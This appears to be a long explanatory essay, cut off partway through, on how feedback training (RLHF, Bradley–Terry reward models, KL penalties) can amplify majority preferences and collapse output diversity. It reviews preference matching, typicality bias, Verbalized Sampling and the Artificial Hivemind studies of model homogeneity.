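# Can feedback-trained models reward ideas most raters reject without converging to the average?

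## How ratings become a training signal, and what it means for an idea to be outvoted

Developers first train a large language model on a vast body of writing to predict the words likely to come next. A model fresh from this stage makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush, then went on to write about internet gambling, plant breeders' rights and the calendar.

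To build a chatbot, developers collect judgements of a model's answers and train the model to give answers that earn good judgements. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for ChatGPT. RLHF is now one of several training stages, but it still matters most where no program can check whether an answer is right.

Raters, whether people or AI models, disagree. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites two early projects with disagreement rates of 23% and 37%, either among trained raters or between raters and researchers. When each answer gets a single score, that score usually favours what most raters like. Whether the trained model can still recognise, value and produce a good idea that most raters reject depends on how the score combines their judgements and why they rejected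 the idea.

### From comparisons to scores

Feedback training usually has three steps. First, developers fine-tune the text predictor on example questions and answers until it answers questions rather than just continuing the text. Next, they show raters two answers to the same question, record which one each rater chooses, and train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those choices. Finally, they train the first model, the *generator*, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. For InstructGPT, the model whose training method ChatGPT followed, OpenAI used about 10,000 examples in the first step, 33,000 questions in the second and 31,000 in the third.

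Raters compare answers because most people can tell a better answer from a worse one without being able to write either. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to language models, had people pick the best of four answers, which made better use of the time they spent reading the question. But a pairwise preference records only which answer a rater chose, not how strongly they preferred it. An early Anthropic interface offered eight grades of preference, but the training still used only which answer won. Lambert also stresses that the winning answer isn't necessarily correct, since both may be wrong and the rater may simply have disliked one less.

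To turn wins into scores, developers mostly use a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here A and B are two answers to the same question, r(A) and r(B) are their scores (the *rewards*), exp is the exponential function, and P is the probability that a rater picks A. The gap between the scores, r(A) − r(B), equals the log-odds that a rater picks A, which is the logarithm of P/(1 − P). Xiao and colleagues use the example of a request to suggest a drink. If three in four raters prefer "coffee" to "tea", the odds are 3 to 1, so coffee's score should exceed tea's by log 3, about 1.1. An even split gives a gap of zero. Training adjusts the reward model until its gaps make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Since raters see only a tiny fraction of the answers a generator could write, the reward model must also extrapolate to answers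 that nobody compared.

The formula doesn't allow for the possibility that the fourth rater is a different sort of person. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) observes that the method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth.

A language model can also do the rating. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used a language model's comparisons for harmlessness, and left the rest of the training unchanged. AI comparisons are attractive partly because they cost less. Lambert puts them at under a cent each, against a dollar or more for a human one. His rule of thumb is that human data have high noise and low bias, and AI data the reverse. This seems worse for outvoted ideas, because a hundred people who disagree at least leave evidence of their disagreement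 in the data, whereas one AI judge asked a hundred times may mostly repeat its own biases. Several studies have found that AI judges tend to favour their own answers. Developers also give AI judges rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a particular question, and an unusual idea's score then depends on whether the rubric's writer foresaw its merits.

### From scores to answers

If reward were all that counted, the best generator would give the top-scoring answer every time. It might also drift into text that scores well only because the reward model is imperfect. Developers therefore charge the generator for moving away from the *base model*, the model as it stood before the feedback training. This charge is the KL penalty. Training looks for the generator π that maximises

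E(r(x, y)) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

In this expression x is a question and y an answer. π(y|x) is the probability that the generator gives answer y to question x, and π₀(y|x) is the base model's probability of doing so. E is the average over questions and over the answers the generator writes. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over those same answers; it is zero when the two models' probabilities match and grows as they part. The weight β sets the size of the charge. A large β holds the generator near the base model and a small β allows larger moves. (Halpern and colleagues use the letter for the inverse quantity, so their large β means a weak penalty.)

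The best possible generator under this objective has an exact form:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The distribution on the right-hand side of this formula maximizes the objective because, apart from a constant, the objective equals −β times the divergence between π and that distribution, and a divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are the same.

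The optimal generator therefore gives each answer its base probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), renormalised. If β is 1 and coffee's reward is still log 3 higher than tea's, the odds of coffee against tea triple. If the base model suggested the two equally often, the generator suggests coffee three times as often as tea, which happens to match the raters. If the base model suggested tea four times as often as coffee, the ratio of coffee to tea becomes 3 to 4, so tea stays ahead although it lost the vote. With a small enough β, even a narrow majority among raters becomes near-unanimity in the generator's output. An answer with a base probability of zero stays at zero, however high its reward. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and fit the generator directly to the comparisons, but they have the same optimum.

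### The average, the majority's choice and the most common answer

People often complain that feedback training pulls models towards "the average", a term that can mean several things that do not always coincide. Suppose a hundred raters compare coffee, tea and kombucha, and each rater's liking for each drink can be scored on a common scale from 0 to 10.

| | Liking: 51 raters | Liking: 30 raters | Liking: 19 raters | Average liking | Average vote share against the other two |
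|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.02 | 51% |
| Tea | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.30 | 65% |
| Kombucha | 1 | 2 | 10 | 3.01 | 34% |

Suppose raters compare coffee, kombucha and tea. Coffee is the majority's choice, beating each rival by 51 votes to 49. Kombucha has the highest average liking because a few people adore it. Nobody ranks tea last, and a Bradley–Terry reward model would score it highest. Halpern and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons and a free choice of score for every answer, the training ranks answers by their *Borda score*, an eighteenth-century voting measure. An answer's Borda score is the share of raters who prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative. The measure favours broadly accepted answers, and critics have long complained that it helps bland options against distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition. Many developers,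 however, first reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority verdict, in which case coffee scores highest.

The most common answer is the one a model gives most often, whether or not anyone likes it. A base model might suggest water more often than the other three drinks together only because its training text did, and that base probability carries over into the optimum.

Kombucha leads on average because nineteen people like it strongly, but pairwise choices do not record how strongly people like a drink. Halpern and colleagues show that two populations can produce identical comparisons even when the average values of the answers differ, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not reliably reveal which drink is better liked. In this example, a model that did converge to the average would serve kombucha, the outvoted drink.

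### Taste, knowledge and time

An *outvoted idea* is one that most raters reject, whether it is good or bad. Sometimes the minority just has different tastes. Xiao and colleagues imagine a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. If four in five customers want the meat, the fifth isn't mistaken, and no further evidence would show that the vegan dish was the right choice.

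In other cases the minority knows better. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, presumably because it is a large, historic city in that state. Those who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg. The same study asked art professionals to guess the price range of twentieth-century artworks. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Voting made the panel worse than its average member at recognizing expensive works, because all the members knew that such works are rare and this shared knowledge was counted once for each of them.

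People may also change their minds later. Suppose a family votes down a camping holiday, goes anyway because the hotel is full, and comes home wanting to repeat it. At the time of the vote, the one enthusiast had no special information and the others reported their preferences correctly, but those preferences later changed. The same may be true of some scientific papers that reviewers rejected and later researchers built upon, though others look more like the Philadelphia example. Lambert notes that reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward while human preferences drift, so a reward model reflects the opinions its raters held when they gave their ratings.

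How a model should treat the minority's view therefore depends on why raters disagree. A generator might offer the vegan dish one time in five, or offer it to the people who want it. In the Harrisburg case, the model should always give the minority's answer. With the holiday, the judge would have to predict what people will come to think. But an 80–20 split looks the same in the training data in all three cases.

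### Scoring, producing and keeping variety

A model might handle outvoted ideas well in one respect and fail in another. *Scoring* is the ability of a reward model or an AI judge to give a good outvoted idea a high score once someone has proposed it. *Producing* is the generator's ability to come up with such an idea, unprompted or on request. *Keeping a varied output* is the generator's ability to keep giving different acceptable answers when many people ask it the same question. If it settles on one or a few answers instead, the failure is called mode collapse.

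The formula for the optimum shows how an answer can score highly and still almost never be produced. With β at 1, a five-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds by about 150. If the base model would have written that answer one time in a billion, the generator will now write it about one time in seven million. Varied output doesn't guarantee the ability to score good ideas highly or to produce them, since a generator can write a hundred different bad ideas, or the same idea in a hundred wordings. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) makes a further distinction within producing, between the view a model expresses by default and its *steerability*, how well it adopts a stated viewpoint when asked. A model can favour one view by default and still argue the opposite on request.

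Scoring should be the easiest of these, since both people and AI models find it easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. This advantage is less certain for outvoted ideas, because the judge learned what "good" means from raters who, by definition, mostly misjudged those ideas or did not care for them.

### What a judge of outvoted ideas has to achieve

Most outvoted ideas on matters of fact are probably wrong. *Majority rules*, an article on how well people weigh the agreement of others, sets out the classic argument for this, Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and certain other conditions hold (most importantly, that voters judge independently), the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. In simulations by Prelec and colleagues, individuals were right 75% of the time and majorities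 86%.

A judge that simply favored unpopular ideas would therefore be useless. If, for illustration, 20 of 1,000 rejected ideas are good, a judge that raises them all also promotes 980 bad ones. A much better judge, which raises 16 of the good ideas and only a tenth of the bad ones, still promotes 98 bad ideas, so only about one in seven of its picks is good. The test for each case is whether the judge raises good outvoted ideas without also raising the many bad ones. A model's high rating of one famous rejected idea is no evidence of that until someone has checked how it rates the ideas that stayed rejected.

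Passing the test is possible with the right kind of information. Prelec and colleagues asked each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others would agree, then picked the answer that proved more popular than people had predicted. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, illustrate the rule with the question of whether Reno, Nevada, lies east or west of Los Angeles. Suppose 30% of people correctly say west and guess that 15% will agree, while the other 70% guess that only 10% will say west. The average prediction for west is then 11.5%, but the actual share is 30%, so the rule picks west. On the capitals, the rule overturned the majority about Philadelphia and kept the majority's correct answer that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. Over 490 questions, it made 21.3% fewer errors than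 majority voting. Prelec said in MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds* that people who expect to be in the minority "deserve some extra attention".

How much they deserve depends on what they know. When Rutchick and colleagues had students forecast American football games, the rule was right 51.4% of the time, while a simple majority vote was right 53.9% of the time. Among the most knowledgeable fifth of the students, the rule did better, at 60.2% against 59.0%, but that is a small difference over 216 games.

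Prelec and colleagues also constructed two questions, one with the right answer yes and the other no, on which ideal reasoners would cast the same votes with the same confidence. No rule that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. Ordinary feedback data contain even less information. They usually record only which response won, not how confident raters were or what they predicted others would choose. A judge trained on these data has to use the content of an outvoted idea, or evidence from outside the vote, to tell whether the idea is good.

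## How narrow majorities and familiar wording crowd out other answers

A reward model can accurately record a split among raters and still help train a generator that almost never gives the minority's answer. One reason is that training can turn a narrow majority among raters into near-unanimity in the generator's answers. The other is that people tend to prefer text that sounds familiar, so they may vote down a good answer for reasons that have little to do with its merits.

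### From 60% of raters to 98% of answers

Suppose the base model gives two answers, A and B, equally often, and 60% of raters prefer A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A's score exceeds B's by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. The optimal generator multiplies the base model's odds of A over B by exp(0.405/β), which equals 1.5 to the power 1/β, so the result depends heavily on β.

| β | Odds of A against B | Share of A | Share of B |
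|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 to 1 | 99.97% | 0.03% |

At β = 1, the generator gives A and B in proportion to the raters' votes. At β = 0.1, it gives A about 98% of the time and B less than 2%, even though 40% of raters preferred B. The raters are the same in every row. Developers choose β to guard against flaws in the reward model, and there is no reason to expect the same value to preserve the raters' proportions.

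A smaller β has the same effect when the majority is narrower. If 51% of raters prefer A, the score gap is only 0.04, but with β = 0.01 the model again gives A 98% of the time. With no penalty, the model always gives A, whether 51% or 99% of raters prefer it.

Whether this amplification does harm depends on why the raters disagree. If 40% of them made an arithmetic mistake, a model that is right 98% of the time is better than one that matches their error rate.

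Xiao and colleagues use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case, in which the trained model hardly ever gives an answer that a substantial share of raters chose. They show that a small β can cause this by itself. At β = 0.1, an answer preferred by 70% of raters makes up more than 99% of the model's answers. They add that a reward model that has overfitted its data may get the gaps between scores wrong, and that adjusting β could then partly correct the scores. But they attribute collapse mainly to the base model. If the base model gives A nine times as often as B, and 40% of raters prefer B, then even at β = 1 the odds become 13.5 to 1 in favour of A, and B's share falls to 7%. If the base model favours B instead, the majority's preferred answer can become the less common one, as in the coffee and tea example.

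Base models are often this lopsided. Using two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, Xiao and colleagues sampled two answers to each of many questions and compared the probabilities that the base model gave them. Very often one answer had nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward models' preferences between the same answers were much more evenly spread. The imbalance is probably due to length. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its *tokens* (words or pieces of words), so a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one. If so, the imbalance need not reflect any view about the question. A two-line case and a ten-line case for the vegan dish would look just as unequal.

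### Matching the vote

Xiao and colleagues' remedy is *preference matching*. It drops the KL penalty and pays the generator for spreading its answers out. Training then looks for the generator that maximises

E(r(x, y) − log π(y|x))

The average of −log π(y|x) is the generator's *entropy*, a standard measure of how spread out its answers are. The best generator under this objective is

π(y|x) = exp(r(x, y)) / S(x)

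where S(x) is the sum of exp(r(x, y)) over all possible answers. The base model has disappeared from the formula. With two answers and a 60–40 vote, the generator gives A 60% of the time, however lopsided the base model was.

Xiao and colleagues derived the entropy term by asking which bonus R(π), depending only on the probability π of the answer given, would lead to this optimum. The conditions for a maximum give a differential equation, πR″ + 2R′ + 1/π = 0, whose solutions all have the form −log π + C₁ + C₂/π. The last two terms add the same amount to the objective whatever the generator does, which leaves only entropy, with a weight of exactly one. The result is equivalent to an ordinary KL penalty with β = 1 and a base model that gives every possible answer equal probability. Replacing the KL divergence with another from the same family does not remove the base model's biases from the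 formula.

The theorem assumes that the generator can represent any distribution over answers, that training finds the best one, and that the scores describe the raters correctly. The last condition is hard to meet when the raters are different sorts of people. In the earlier example of a hundred drinkers, 51 like coffee best, 30 tea and 19 kombucha. If developers fit a Bradley–Terry model to the drinkers' pairwise choices and the generator matches it perfectly, the generator will suggest tea about 48% of the time, coffee 32% and kombucha 20%. These shares don't match the drinkers' first choices because no single set of Bradley–Terry scores describes all three groups.

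Matching the raters is also not always desirable. Xiao and colleagues call for it only on questions with no single correct answer. If some raters wrongly said that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, a perfectly matched model would keep giving that answer as often as they did.

In practice, the first version of the method also produced gibberish. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token answers. Nearly all of them are meaningless, and a reward model trained on sensible text may score those inaccurately. Without a base model to constrain it, the generator produced such answers. Its perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary training; high perplexity usually means unnatural text. The Llama model did better, but one of its samples, on why birds migrate, ended with the word "thank" repeated hundreds of times.

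Xiao and colleagues therefore applied matching only to answers whose base probability exceeded a threshold, and kept the ordinary KL penalty for the rest. This restored readable text and brought the generators closer to their reward models. The KL divergence between the two, measured over pairs of answers, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. These are useful gains on small models, though they show closer agreement with the reward model, not necessarily with the raters.

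Closer matching also came with less variety in the Llama model, whose output had an entropy of 0.79 after the new training, compared with 1.05 after the ordinary kind. Its answers were also more than twice as long after the new training. The remedy does not protect an answer that is both unpopular with raters and improbable under the base model, because such an answer falls below the threshold.

### Answers that tie

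The base model can crowd out a good answer even when nobody disagrees about its quality. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, work this out by comparing two answers, y₁ and y₂, under the optimal generator:

log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) = log(π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

If the two rewards are equal, the last term is zero and β drops out. The optimal generator then gives the two answers in the same proportion as the base model. If the base model wrote one good answer fifteen times as often as another, so does the optimal generator, and weakening the penalty by lowering β does not change that. Such ties are routine when a program marks mathematical answers, because every correct answer earns the same reward.

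The penalty leaves answers with equal rewards at the base model's proportions. When the penalty is weak and rewards differ even slightly, the opposite problem appears, and the higher-rewarded answer almost entirely displaces the other. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a common setting. At that value, if the base model gives two answers equally often, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-rewarded one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

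Between these cases, β determines whether a higher score or a higher base probability wins. In the 60–40 example with a base model that favours B by nine to one, the two answers are equally likely when β = 0.405/log 9, or about 0.18. Below that value the generator gives A more often, and above it the generator gives B more often. An outvoted answer can therefore remain the more common one under a strong penalty if the base model already favoured it. An idea that is both outvoted and rarer in the base model is less likely than its rival at every value of β, because both terms of the formula count against it.

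GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the best solution to the training objective often has little variety, so better optimisation will not fix the loss. Their proposal, one of several new objectives that reward variety, raises the rewards of good answers that the base model rarely gives. It applies only to answers that score above a quality threshold, so it can make a rare answer more likely if raters like it, but not if they rejected it.

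### What the KL penalty protects

Other researchers have reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that the KL penalty preserves variety, but one version of this claim is very weak. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that the penalty "prevents mode collapse", meaning that the optimal generator gives every answer some probability if the base model does. In the 60–40 example at β = 0.01, B keeps a non-zero probability, but it is about one in 4 × 10¹⁷, too small for B to appear in practice.

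In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained very small language models to find routes through a network of 100 points. Each model first learned from example routes, then practised on its own attempts, earning a reward of 1 for a valid route and 0 for an invalid one. Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training problems, but its routes kept getting less varied afterwards, until a hundred attempts at the same problem all produced the same route. With the penalty, the model kept finding many different routes but did not reach 100% accuracy on the training problems. A stronger penalty increased variety and lowered accuracy.

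Chance reduces variety even when every valid route earns the same reward. Once all of a model's attempts succeed, each update makes whichever route it happened to try slightly more likely. These changes cancel out on average, but their effect on variety does not, because a route that becomes rare by chance is tried less often and has fewer opportunities to recover. Wang and colleagues prove that, at this stage, the expected distance from an even spread over the valid options never shrinks.

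The same drift may explain the result of an experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model to answer with 1 or 2 and rewarded both equally. Across a range of small penalties, all but one of the ordinary training runs ended with the model always giving the same answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. Their formula for equally rewarded answers predicts that the optimal model keeps the base model's proportions, so unless those proportions were already extreme, the runs lost more variety than they would have at the optimum.

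Both sides can be right because they compare the penalised generator with different things. Wang and colleagues compare it with a generator trained without any penalty, which can lose good answers by accident. GX-Chen and colleagues compare it with an ideal generator that gives all good answers high probability. The penalty preserves whatever variety the base model had. That is useful if the base model used ten routes fairly evenly, but if it gave one of two good answers 95% of the time, the penalty preserves that imbalance too. Wang and colleagues make much the same point when they call the penalty double-edged, since it stops a valid but unusual step from either vanishing or becoming common.

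*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure towards collapse. On this account, the KL penalty only counteracts this pressure, and developers have to tune it carefully.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows how delicate that tuning can be. When answers are simply right or wrong, infinitely many generators are perfect, from one that repeats a single right answer to one that gives them all. As β, the weight of the KL penalty, shrinks towards zero, the optimal generator approaches the base model with its wrong answers removed and the proportions among its right answers unchanged. In theory, then, even a tiny penalty preserves the base model's variety among right answers.

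In practice, a generator may be unable to represent that ideal. Dymetman built a toy example with 27 possible answers, each a string of three digits drawn from 0, 1 and 2. The nine strings whose first and last digits matched were right. The generator chose each digit based only on the one before it, so it could not compare the third digit with the first. Repeating one digit ensured a match. At β = 0.2 the trained generator gave 000, 111 or 222 in 97% of cases, and at β = 0.1 it gave 000 alone in 97%. The ideal generator would have given the other six right answers about half the time.

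The restricted generator could have come much closer to this ideal, but only by making more mistakes, and when β is small the objective penalizes mistakes more than lost variety. Large language models are far more flexible than this toy model, so its percentages should not be applied to them. The toy model does show that the formula for the optimum can overestimate how much variety survives.

### A shared taste for the familiar

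All of this could happen even with accurate scores. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that the scores are also skewed, because raters prefer text that reads the way they expect. They call this *typicality bias* and draw on findings in psychology that people come to like things they encounter often, tend to judge easily read text as truer and better, and look less critically at information that fits their beliefs.

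Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π₀(y|x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real merit. The base model's log-probability, log π₀(y|x), is a proxy for familiarity, because a model trained to predict a vast amount of writing gives typical text high probability. The weight α sets the strength of the bias. When α is positive, the more typical of two equally good answers gets the higher score. The last term, ε(x), is noise that depends only on the question, so it cancels out when raters compare two answers to the same question.

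Suppose α is 0.5 and two jokes are equally funny, but the base model tells the first one 2.25 times as often as the second. The first joke's score is then higher by 0.5 × log 2.25 = 0.405. This is the same gap as in the earlier example, so 60% of raters will choose the familiar joke. Someone who saw only the votes could not tell this from a case in which 60% of people found the first joke funnier.

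Training then makes matters worse. Putting the biased reward into the formula for the optimal generator gives a factor of exp(α · log π₀(y|x)/β), which is the same as π₀(y|x) to the power α/β. Multiplying this by the π₀(y|x) that was already there yields

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Familiarity now counts twice, once through the base model and once through the raters. For answers of equal merit, training raises the base model's odds to the power γ. At β = 0.1 and α = 0.5, γ is 6, and the odds of 2.25 to 1 between the two jokes become 130 to 1. Unbiased raters would have rated the jokes equally, and the odds would have stayed at 2.25 to 1 for any β.

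With this bias, a good but unfamiliar answer becomes as likely as a familiar rival only if its lead in true merit equals (α + β) times the logarithm of the base model's odds in favour of the rival. If α is zero, developers can make the required lead as small as they like by reducing β, but if α is 0.5, they cannot bring it below half of that logarithm. An answer that the base model gives a hundred times less often than its rival then needs a lead of at least 2.3, which means that ten out of eleven raters would choose it if familiarity had no effect.

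To test whether raters have this bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated individual answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with the same correctness rating, and found that the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B supplied the probabilities and 0.65 when another base model, GLM 4.5, supplied them, each with a margin of 0.07. Chance alone would very rarely produce estimates that far from zero.

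The estimate may measure more than bias. Two equally correct answers may still differ in clarity or organisation, and clear writing may also be more typical, so some of the measured preference could be a sound judgement of quality. The α of 0.57 from this test also does not translate directly into a value of γ, because Zhang and colleagues measured typicality per token, while the formula for the trained generator uses the probability of the whole answer. The test gives good evidence that raters favour typical text, but much weaker evidence about how strongly this preference narrows a particular model's output.

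### Asking for five jokes instead of one

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no training. A chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same one each time. With their method, Verbalized Sampling, the user instead asks for five jokes and the probability of each. The idea is that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any request, which is a stock joke when the request is for one joke. When the request is for several jokes with probabilities, the most typical response is a varied set, which may resemble the range the model learned before feedback training.

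They tried it on leading 2025 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. To measure variety, they used another model to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scored how much the lists differed on a scale from 0, meaning all the texts were alike, to 100.

| | One answer at a time | Several at once | Several at once, with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
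| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

The method raised variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking for one answer at a time. Much of this gain came from asking for several answers at once. For jokes, a plain list produced almost nine-tenths of the gain. Human ratings of pairs of texts, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), showed the same pattern for jokes. The average rose from 1.83 to 2.93 with a plain list and to 3.01 with probabilities. For stories, the plain list hardly helped, moving the average from 2.74 to 2.76, while asking for probabilities raised it to 3.06.

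The extra variety was also useful for training. In one experiment in *Verbalized Sampling*, GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 competition-style mathematics questions, another model supplied worked solutions, and a smaller model trained on the results. The smaller model averaged 27.2% on three mathematics tests before this training. Its average fell to 26.1% after training on questions written one at a time, but rose to 30.5% with questions from a plain list and to 32.7% with questions from Verbalized Sampling.

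Users can also push a model towards less typical answers by asking for responses with a probability below a set figure, such as 1%. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, lower figures gave more varied poems, stories and jokes. Zhang and colleagues estimate that their method recovers about two-thirds of the base model's variety in creative writing. This means that feedback training had hidden much of the variety without destroying it.

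Verbalized Sampling, however, changes only what people ask of a finished generator, so the typicality term stays in the reward model's scores. Suppose a developer uses the method to collect five equally good jokes and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. With a positive α, that will be the most familiar joke, and the other four will be discarded. If the developer uses the same scores for another round of training, the generator will learn to prefer the familiar joke again. The method helps keep a generator's output varied, and perhaps helps it produce an unusual idea, but it doesn't make the reward model better at scoring that idea on its merits.

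Collecting more ratings would not remove typicality bias either. Amplification does harm only when raters disagree, since a unanimous vote leaves no minority to crowd out, and developers can at least record the disagreement and check how training changed it. Typicality bias has an effect even when raters agree. If every rater finds two jokes equally funny and leans slightly towards the familiar one, adding a thousand raters with the same leaning will only make the reward model learn that preference more reliably.

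## Seventy models, and twenty-five raters for each answer

Feedback training can crowd out unusual answers in theory and in small experiments. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar the answers from more than 70 finished language models are. They also measured how closely the scores from reward models and AI judges match human ratings, including for answers the raters disagree about. NeurIPS (2025), a leading machine-learning conference, gave the paper a Best Paper Award.

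### Fifty answers to the same question

Jiang and colleagues started with 37,426 short English questions that people had asked GPT-4. They used a language model to select those with many acceptable answers. The resulting 26,070 open-ended questions make up the dataset they named Infinity-Chat. About 58% ask for creative writing and 15% ask for ideas, with some overlap between categories.

For the experiment they took 100 of the questions and had each model answer each one 50 times, at settings that allow a good deal of randomness. As in the tests of Verbalized Sampling, another model, called an *embedding model*, then turned every answer into a list of numbers, or vector. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

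sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two vectors, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and unrelated texts usually score close to 0.

Each model answered each question 50 times, and in 79% of model-question pairs the average similarity among those answers exceeded 0.8. Answers to randomly paired questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave the same nine words. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, their 1,250 answers formed a large cluster around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver" in a two-dimensional plot.

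### How high is 0.8?

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that 0.8 looks high only when compared with scores for answers to unrelated questions. Two metaphors about time share a topic, a language and a format even if they express different ideas. A fairer comparison uses pairs that answer the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

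They built that comparison from 43 models' original answers, which Jiang and colleagues had shared. In one version they grouped answers by their embeddings, and in the other they had a language model label each answer's main idea. Pairs of answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.72 with the first method and 0.70 with the second, and 32% and 20% of these pairs passed 0.8. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61% of pairs passed 0.8 under min-p sampling, a way of drawing words that its inventors recommend for variety. That is two to three times the share for answers with different ideas, so some convergence remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated questions suggests.

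Schaeffer and colleagues also got a different result for the time metaphors. They collected 750 answers from 15 mostly newer models and had a language model note what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. A weaver appeared in 13.6%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket, and many other images appeared less often. (The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors.) In the original models' answers, the river's share was 90.2% and weaving's only 3.3%. The metaphors therefore didn't form two clusters, but the models still hardly look inventive. Most of the rarer images came from answers that listed several options, and among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, 85% chose the river. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, which made it a favourable example for the original argument.

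Neither team measured how varied people are. The Allen School (2026), the computer science school at the University of Washington where the research took place, introduced it by saying that ten people might write ten unique metaphors about time. But the river is an ancient image, and many people could well favour it too. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of answers from online workers, but left it out because they suspected that language models had written most of it.

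They also tested whether rewording the request would make the answers more varied. Telling a model that it was a poet known for startling imagery nearly tripled one measure of how many directions the pooled answers spread in. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a labelling model could classify. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and the labelling model failed to classify about twice as many answers. They did not check whether the new metaphors were any good. So prompting raises variety by some measures, as it did with Verbalized Sampling, but this experiment is weak evidence that it produces more ideas.

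The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* words its claims more carefully than the version the critics quoted. The plot's caption now describes "two visually prominent regions" instead of "two primary clusters", and the paper states that the similarity of unrelated answers is "not a matched baseline". The earlier version concluded that lasting variety required changes to training, although it tested none. The current one calls training "another crucial component" alongside methods applied when a model is used. It still describes the overall effect as pronounced.

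The finding that individual models repeat themselves has held up best. Schaeffer and colleagues tested their own newer set of models and found an average similarity of 0.805 between one model's answers to the same request, in line with the original result. They don't dispute the number, but they do dispute how much of it reflects repeated ideas.

### The same meaning in different words

Two answers can be similar in meaning, wording or style without being similar in the other two. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared answers with 25 separate measures, from meaning and vocabulary to the use of bullet points.

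They first checked the measures against the judgments of eight annotators, who rated 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning and of form. Embedding similarity correlated with the ratings of meaning at 0.42, while a method that matched the answers sentence by sentence reached 0.61. Its correlation with the ratings of form was 0.14, too low to distinguish from chance. One pair with an embedding similarity of 0.85 got 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

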